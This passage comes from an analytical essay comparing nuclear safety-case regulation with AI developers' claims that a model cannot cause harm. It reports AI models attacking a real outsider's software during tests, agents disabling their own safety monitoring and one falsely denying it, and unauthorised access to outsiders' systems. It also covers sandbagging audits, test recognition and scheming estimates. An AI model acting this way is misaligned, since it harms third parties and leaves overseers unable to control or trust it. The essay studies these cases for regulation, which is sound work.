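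Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that removing the material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model therefore failed on 19% of the test instead of 9.5%, twice as often. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so general progress had added 57.5 percentage points, and removing the material took away only 9.5 of them, or about a sixth.

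This is probably because finding a weakness in a program takes much the same skill as understanding and repairing it. Removing the data would work better for a capability that depends on particular facts than for one that comes from general programming skill. Anyone who downloads the model can also train it further, so an argument that the model lacks a capability has to hold after such training.

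Independent tests also show that the model remained highly capable. In July, British and American government institutes found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3's successor did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. No open-weight model had reached this level before.

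None of this contradicts what Moonshot claimed. It said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and Mythos 5 was no longer even Anthropic's most capable model. A reader who took the headlines about reduced hacking ability to mean that the model was incapable, or less capable than Kimi K3, would have been badly wrong. But Moonshot's aim does not address an important risk, which is that a capability a few companies control behind safeguards becomes harder to contain once anyone can download it, even if the frontier has not moved.

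### Claude Mythos 5 and claims about behaviour

Early tests of behaviour gave some reassurance. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, examined whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as programming assistants, and found no confirmed case. Two of the models often refused to help with some of the research, but they did so openly.

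In July 2026, AISI found a serious failure of another kind. During an AISI hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on and the model's cyber safeguards switched off, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. AISI reported that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

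The incident was hard to interpret at first. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI was unsure how far the model had treated the situation as fictional. If the model had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise, the incident would be weaker evidence of a bad disposition.

AISI replayed the incident in simulation, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. The model then usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run they observed when they let it resume the task. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack prevented this in 22 of 25 runs.

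The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often invalid, and the invalid ones always favoured continuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task. They are less certain about its cause because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

The gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did is the most damaging finding for claims that a model would not do something. A developer could have questioned the model, received sound answers and put them in a safety case. Those answers would not have predicted the model's actions, just as a steelmaker's certificate that does not match the steel does not show how the steel will perform.

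To see whether the behaviour was more general, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt | Main reason when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
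| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros in the table mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked impractical, so its zero is partly evidence of inability, and a more capable model with the same disposition might have gone ahead. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it reasoned that the attack was wrong or outside the task, which is better evidence of good behaviour.

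Even that evidence is uncertain. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, whereas the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The newer models may have behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point. GPT-6 Astra's result is doubtful for another reason, since in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

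The rates do not show how often ordinary users will encounter such behaviour, because every scenario was a hacking exercise that had already gone badly and the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. The Record reported that AISI wanted people to interpret the original incident "with caution and nuance". The findings refute a claim that Mythos 5 would reliably stay within the limits of its task, but they do not show that it set out to harm anyone.

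### Counting the incidents

Developers' own records contain more cases, but they are hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search missed, and was found while the company was assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

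The first search resembles the inspections at Sizewell A and Doel 3, where people first looked for flaws in the wrong places. The second search provides stronger evidence than a vessel's owner usually can, because software leaves a record of nearly everything it does. But that search still depends on a filter, which passed only 9.2 million transcripts to another Claude model for closer review.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026). A few days later, it described two more in which agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026). One agent then falsely denied having done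 so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

OpenAI used the word "benign", but it did not claim that the agents are harmless, nor that the cases prove them hostile. We cannot tell from the published list how common such behaviour is, because it gives the number of incidents but not the number of tasks the agents performed, and it includes only what OpenAI noticed and chose to disclose. The two monitoring cases make that second limit more serious, because an agent that weakens the monitoring makes its later misbehaviour less likely to be noticed and listed.

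## How a regulator could judge such a claim about AI

ONR developed its questions for steel reactor vessels, but most of them are about evidence, and a regulator could put them to an AI developer. Some work nearly as well for AI, while others rely on facts about steel that have no equivalent in AI.

### Is there really no protection?

No practicable equipment could deal with a burst vessel, so ONR will consider a claim that the vessel cannot burst. Many AI developers could not justify a similar claim this way, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can block dangerous requests, monitor users, restrict access and switch the model off. If the company argues that its model is too weak to need these safeguards, it may be doing so to avoid the work of building them. ONR warns its inspectors about arguments made for this reason.

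An open-weight model is more like a vessel, because its developer cannot monitor or withdraw it after release. But engineers leave out a second vessel because adding one would be impracticable, whereas the developer could have kept its model private. A regulator should ask why the developer released it. There may be a good reason, such as letting outside researchers study the model, but that benefit does not make the harm less likely.

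In its 2026 draft principles, ONR asks for evidence that accidents with large or early releases of radioactivity are either physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. To show that they are extremely unlikely, a developer needs suitable safety measures at several levels of defence in depth, as well as low accident frequencies. No law of physics stops a computer program from giving dangerous advice, so an AI developer would normally have to meet the second standard.

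The question also has to cover the model's whole life. The designer of the UK ABWR assumed that a failure at full power was always the worst case, and so overlooked a way for the reactor to lose water during a shutdown. An AI developer might similarly assume that the danger begins with public release. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, point out that a model could cause unacceptable harm earlier, while its developer is training it, testing it or using it for research. At those stages, testers may also have switched the safeguards off, as they had when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project.

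Clymer and colleagues want an inability argument to hold even if the model runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A regulator could therefore ignore the safeguards when judging what a model can do, but still require them. ONR similarly judged the UK EPR's main coolant pipe as though the plant had no emergency cooling, although it did.

### Which evidence counts as separate

An AI developer could offer a counterpart to each of the four legs in TAGSI's scheme:

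| Leg of a vessel's case | Possible AI counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Design and manufacture | Records of the data and methods used in training | Developers discover many abilities only after training |
| Functional testing | Capability tests with thorough elicitation | The model may recognise the test or underperform on purpose |
| Failure analysis | Study of the model's internal workings | Nobody can yet calculate a model's abilities from its structure |
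| Forewarning of failure | Monitoring and incident reports | The developer has to be able to see how people use the model |

Failure analysis has the weakest counterpart in AI, so an argument that an AI system is unable to cause harm rests mostly on capability tests. If one team runs all the tests with the same tools, they count as a single line of evidence, however many there are. The tests are more independent when different organisations run them and use different methods to elicit the system's capabilities.

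Arguments about different subjects may also share a weakness. Balesni and colleagues consider "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. They split the chance of harm into three parts:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes)

A developer might estimate each of the three parts at 10%, which gives 0.1% overall. The multiplication is correct because each probability assumes the one before it. But if there is a 5% chance that the model recognised the tests behind all three estimates as tests, there is a 5% chance that the 0.1% figure is meaningless. Balesni and colleagues offer the formula as an aid to reasoning and say that numerical estimates from current methods would very likely be badly calibrated.

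The list of possible attacks is another shared weakness. A developer uses it to choose what to test, what to leave out of the training data and what the monitoring system should detect. If the list omits a route to harm, all three will miss it. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Whoever writes the risk case would have a reason to look for routes that the developer had missed.

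### A margin for capability

The AI counterpart of the defect size margin would be:

capability margin = capability needed to cause the harm ÷ greatest capability the model might have by the end of the approval

The lower figure should allow for abilities that the testers failed to bring out and for later improvements.

Test scores are a poor measure for this purpose. A 40 mm crack is twice as deep as a 20 mm one, but a model that scores 60% is not necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 30%, because the remaining questions may be much harder. A better measure might be the length of the tasks the model can complete, in hours of a skilled person's work. It would still be rough, since tasks of the same length can need quite different skills.

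The upper figure is harder to find. Engineers measure toughness by breaking specimens, but researchers cannot let people carry out real attacks to see how much help they need. Researchers must instead estimate the harmful level of help from exercises and expert opinion. There is also no precedent for how large the margin should be. ONR's target of two came from studies of thick steel and would be arbitrary for AI.

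*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer might allow for later improvements in a model's capabilities. Its example allowance covers a year's expected improvement in the instructions and software that people use with the model, and further training with more than 10% of the computing power used in the original training. Once progress uses up this allowance, the developer has to prepare a new safety case. Similarly, a reactor operator counts heating and cooling cycles against the number assumed in the design.

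The same sketch defines unacceptable risk as a chance of 10⁻⁷ per year or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Buhl and colleagues present it only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound. The threshold matches TAGSI's for an incredible vessel failure, but capability tests could not come close to showing that a model's risk is below it. If there were even a 1% chance that a developer's inability argument was wrong, the model's chance of causing such an event in that case would have to be less than one in 100,000 per year to stay below the threshold.

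### Blind trials with planted flaws

AI researchers have started to run blind trials like those for crack inspectors. In early 2025, a group led by Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but could not examine its internal workings or training data, failed. The exercise did not test the teams on models without a hidden objective, so it could not measure how often auditors would raise a false alarm.

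Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A "red team" of three or four people produced five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they did badly on certain tests unless the request contained a password. With the password, their scores rose by at least ten percentage points, which showed that they still had the ability. The other three were harmless. To confuse the auditors, the red team could also give any model odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

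A "blue team" of similar size then had up to 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. The team read transcripts, varied the instructions and used probes, which are simple statistical tools for finding signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. In a second phase of up to 80 hours, they could also train the models, and they got two of the five right. Calling all five harmless would have given three correct answers but missed both sandbagging models.

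Probes did better than reading transcripts and correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models. But the double negatives set off false alarms, and the blue team found the results hard to trust.

The trial's results on elicitation were more encouraging. Training a sandbagging model on one correct answer from the relevant test restored its full performance every time. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was an unreliable way to identify sandbagging. This matters less for an inability argument, because the regulator needs to know what the model can do, whether or not it was hiding the ability. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training for now.

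Training on examples from other tests did not work, which is an important limitation because a developer worried about a new kind of attack may have no correct example to train on. Taylor and colleagues also warn that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to recover than abilities that a model conceals as part of a plan. But their trial may have been too hard in another respect, because the red team deliberately trained the models to fool auditors, and faults that arise by accident might be easier to spot.

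The whole project, including a practice round, used ten models and one blue team, so it provides no reliable detection rate. Trials of crack inspectors also cover too few cases to provide one, but the technical justification makes up for this with the physics of sound. Nobody has a comparable theory of hidden abilities. ENIQ's rule is that an inspection can qualify only for specified defects. Under that rule, an auditor might qualify to find abilities locked behind a password, but not to find anything a future model might hide.

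Even so, a regulator could reasonably ask auditors to pass a blind trial before it relied on their failure to find a problem. The trial should include harmless models, as this one did, because an auditor who accuses every model gives the regulator no useful information.

### Warning before harm

ONR expects a reactor's owner to compare how fast damage to the steel could grow with how fast the owner could respond. An AI developer could make the same comparison for an attack. If a company reviews suspicious activity once a day and needs two hours to withdraw a model, it may stop a criminal campaign that takes weeks, but not an attack that takes an afternoon.

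A serious incident is also a late warning. If monitoring shows that a model has helped someone carry out a damaging attack, the inability claim was already false. The developer can then only limit the harm, much as once a crack has grown through a pipe and started to leak, a reactor operator can only shut down. Capability tests can give an earlier warning if the developer repeats them whenever new tools or training methods appear.

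Not every change to an AI system needs a full set of new tests. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), ONR's report on proposed uses of AI in the nuclear industry, warns that both planned upgrades and unnoticed shifts in data can invalidate earlier assurance. It recommends assessing the effect of each change to decide how much to retest. A regulator could ask an AI developer to agree on rules for retesting before release, when the company has less reason to play down a particular change.

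### An illustration with invented figures

Suppose a company wants to run a model on its own servers for a year. The company claims that the model cannot help a person with technical training but no hacking experience disable a water utility's control systems. It therefore proposes not to monitor for such attacks.

| Question | What the regulator finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | The company could monitor requests at a moderate cost | The claim cannot replace monitoring |
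| Separate legs | Two teams tested the model, but with the same exercises and tools | Their results count as one leg |
| Margin | The model can complete tasks that take an expert 8 hours, and the attack would take 40 | The margin depends on the allowances |
| Qualification | In blind trials, the auditors uncovered the hidden ability in seven models out of eight | The tests deserve some trust, but one failure in eight is significant |
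| Forewarning | The company reviews its records weekly, and an attack could take two days | Reviews are too slow |

The simple margin is 40 ÷ 8, or five. But the regulator thinks better elicitation might have raised the 8 hours to 12, and that new tools could double that to 24 over the year. The year-end margin would then be 40 ÷ 24, or about 1.7.

If the regulator used the nuclear target of two, the model could reach 20 hours before the margin became too small. At the assumed rate of growth, that would take almost nine months. The date depends heavily on the estimate of how much work the attack requires. If the attack took 30 hours of expert work, the margin would fall to two after about four months. If it took 20 hours, the margin would be too small from the start.

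The regulator would reject the company's proposal as it stands. It might accept the inability argument for a few months as one reason for confidence, if the company also monitored requests and reviewed them within hours.

### Where the comparison with steel breaks down

Metallurgists know the main ways thick steel fails. The flakes in the Belgian vessels surprised their owner, but forgemasters already knew how to prevent them. AI developers have no settled list of the ways a model can fail. Lee and colleagues add that testers often lack a stable standard of correct behaviour, so they compare the model with an existing system and argue that the model is no worse. The existing system may never have been certified.

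If the safety case for a vessel turns out to be wrong, engineers can still estimate the risk from the known failure rate of ordinary vessels. AI models have no such known rate, so two regulators who agreed that a model's safety case had a 10% chance of being unsound could still disagree by a factor of thousands about the remaining risk.

Neutrons make a reactor vessel brittle over decades, and test specimens inside the reactor show the damage in advance. An AI model does not wear out, but a newly published technique may suddenly make every copy of it more capable.

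Steel also reflects sound the same way whether or not it is being inspected. Evidence from 2026 shows that leading AI models often recognise when they are being tested. This leaves testers unsure whether good results will hold in ordinary use, and more tests of the same kind would not remove this doubt.

In other ways a model is easier to examine. The owner of a vessel has to rely on small specimens that may differ from the wall, whereas a developer can test an exact copy of its model, alter it and run it millions of times without harming the original. But every copy has the same flaws. ONR notes in its draft principles that duplicate equipment gives no protection against errors in design or software, which can affect all the duplicates at once. A developer has the same problem if it uses one copy of a model to check another.

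Running so many tests helps most when testers know what to look for and the model does not change its behaviour when tested. A regulator should therefore give the most trust to a claim that a model cannot do something when the model is simple and has a wide safety margin, and the least when the model may be able to recognise the test.

### How ONR treats software and AI in nuclear plants

British inspectors were cautious about software long before modern AI. Under their earlier guidance, the best reliability anyone could justifiably claim for a computer-based safety system was one failure in 10,000 demands, although the guidance left room for a stronger claim if software engineering improved. For a system that has to act once a year, this limit implies a failure rate a thousand times TAGSI's figure for an incredible vessel failure. The current guide, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems*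 (2023), is due for review in December 2026.

Under ONR's 2026 draft principles, an owner that cannot show that one system is reliable enough may use different kinds of system together, so that each one does not have to be as reliable. The draft also says that if AI helps to write a safety case, the owner has to check the output and tell readers if AI substantially influenced the content. This rule would also be sensible for AI developers, who might use one of their models to help write the safety case for another.

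The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) state in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. They also think most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of their safety. Where a failure would matter, they want confidence to come from the surrounding system. For example, conventional equipment could keep an AI controller's outputs within a safe range even if the AI made an error. The paper is not formal guidance, and the regulators accept that better methods may appear.

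More recent work has not changed this position much. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a study for ONR by the British safety consultancy Adelard, distinguishes failures that monitors can easily detect from answers that are plausible but wrong. It rates the second kind as the greater risk, because both monitors and human operators may miss them. Adelard recommends starting with uses that have little effect on safety, and thinks a mature approach to more complex systems may take three to ten years to develop.

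ONR's 2026 report on sandboxing, in which regulators and companies explore a proposed technology together, summarises research that found no suitable way to assure AI when the consequences of failure are significant. But the same research concluded that plants could use AI widely in combination with other technology, and ONR now sees signs that good system design may be enough for some safety purposes. ONR looked at two narrow uses of image recognition and found no fundamental conflict with British regulation. It advises operators to start with strict controls and relax them only as experience shows they are unnecessary.

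The nuclear industry is interested in using AI to find defects in inspection images. Developers have few real defects to train such a system on, because manufacturing rarely produces them in nuclear components. They may have to use artificial defects, as the organisers of ultrasonic trials did.

ONR has accepted claims that a steel vessel will not burst, but it does not accept similar claims about an AI component. AI developers could object that ONR has an easier choice than they do, because a plant can use a simple electronic circuit instead of AI, and its engineers know exactly what the AI controls. A general-purpose assistant has no simple substitute, which may justify tolerating more risk for the sake of its benefits. But its users may connect it to almost anything, and there is no surrounding plant to contain a mistake, so an inability claim is harder to believe.

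### What the law allows

AI laws give authorities weaker powers than ONR has over reactors.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to providing a procedure for inability claims. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission must reject arguments it finds unsubstantiated, and the developer then remains subject to stricter duties, which include testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models, imposing fines and requiring developers to restrict or withdraw a model. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

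A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state can therefore penalise a dishonest claim, but the law does not let it block a model when an honest claim rests on weak evidence.

No American federal statute requires developers to submit a safety case before releasing a model, although the government can restrict models by other means, such as export controls. In Britain, AISI tests models in cooperation with their developers but does not license them.

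### Three ways to answer the claim

A regulator could refuse to consider claims that a model is unable to cause a particular harm. It could still allow the model, but the developer would have to assume that the model could cause the harm and show that its safeguards were sufficient. The case for refusal is that nobody can verify such claims as rigorously as the potential harm requires, and that developers have had to give up several of them as their models improved.

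Refusing to accept such a claim would be excessive for weak models. A small program that translates restaurant menus does not need protection against helping to build weapons, because it lacks the ability. A regulator who ignored this would waste effort on harmless products. Developers might also put less work into capability tests if the results could never count in their favour, and regulators need those tests to decide which models are dangerous.

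Another option is to accept an inability claim only in support of other safeguards. ONR treats leak-before-break this way, and nuclear regulators take a similar approach to AI inside a plant. If the claim proves false, monitoring and restricted access may still prevent the harm. They offer less protection if they can fail for the same reason as the claim. A model that can hide its abilities from testers may also be able to hide its actions from a monitor, so the regulator would have to test the safeguards against the most capable model that the evidence doesn't rule out. The policy would also be hard for open-weight developers to meet, because they have few safeguards to offer after release.

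A regulator's last option is to accept the claim for a limited time and set conditions for withdrawing approval. Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators approve a model for a fixed period and reassess it before extending the approval. In the meantime, auditors would keep checking the safety case, and regulators would revoke approval if new evidence invalidated the case. A regulator could specify in advance what would trigger withdrawal, such as a test score above the agreed allowance, a serious incident, further training or the discovery that the model had underperformed on purpose.

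Such conditions can work. In Belgium, the experiments that FANC required after the 2013 restart led the owner to shut both reactors again, but the reactors had already run for months on the basis of faulty evidence. A time limit protects people when a safety margin shrinks slowly, but it does little if the claim was false from the start. This matters for AI because a model could reach millions of users on its first day.

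Deadlines also tend to get extended, as the one for replacing the vessel head at Flamanville 3 was. In its draft principles, ONR tells inspectors not to accept a higher risk solely because it will be brief, and to be cautious when an operator repeatedly asks for more time. An AI company with paying customers would have a strong reason to ask for extensions. A regulator cannot enforce an expiry date for an open-weight model, because people will keep their copies after the approval ends.

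For a model that could cause mass harm if the claim were false, the strongest policy combines the last two options by accepting the claim only alongside working safeguards and only until a set date. The regulator could accept an inability claim on its own for a model so far below the harmful level that no plausible test error would close the gap. Open-weight models should have to meet that standard before release, since the developer cannot add safeguards to them or withdraw them afterwards. This would delay or prevent the release of some harmless models. How much delay is acceptable depends on the value of open models as well as their risks, and cannot be determined from the nuclear comparison.
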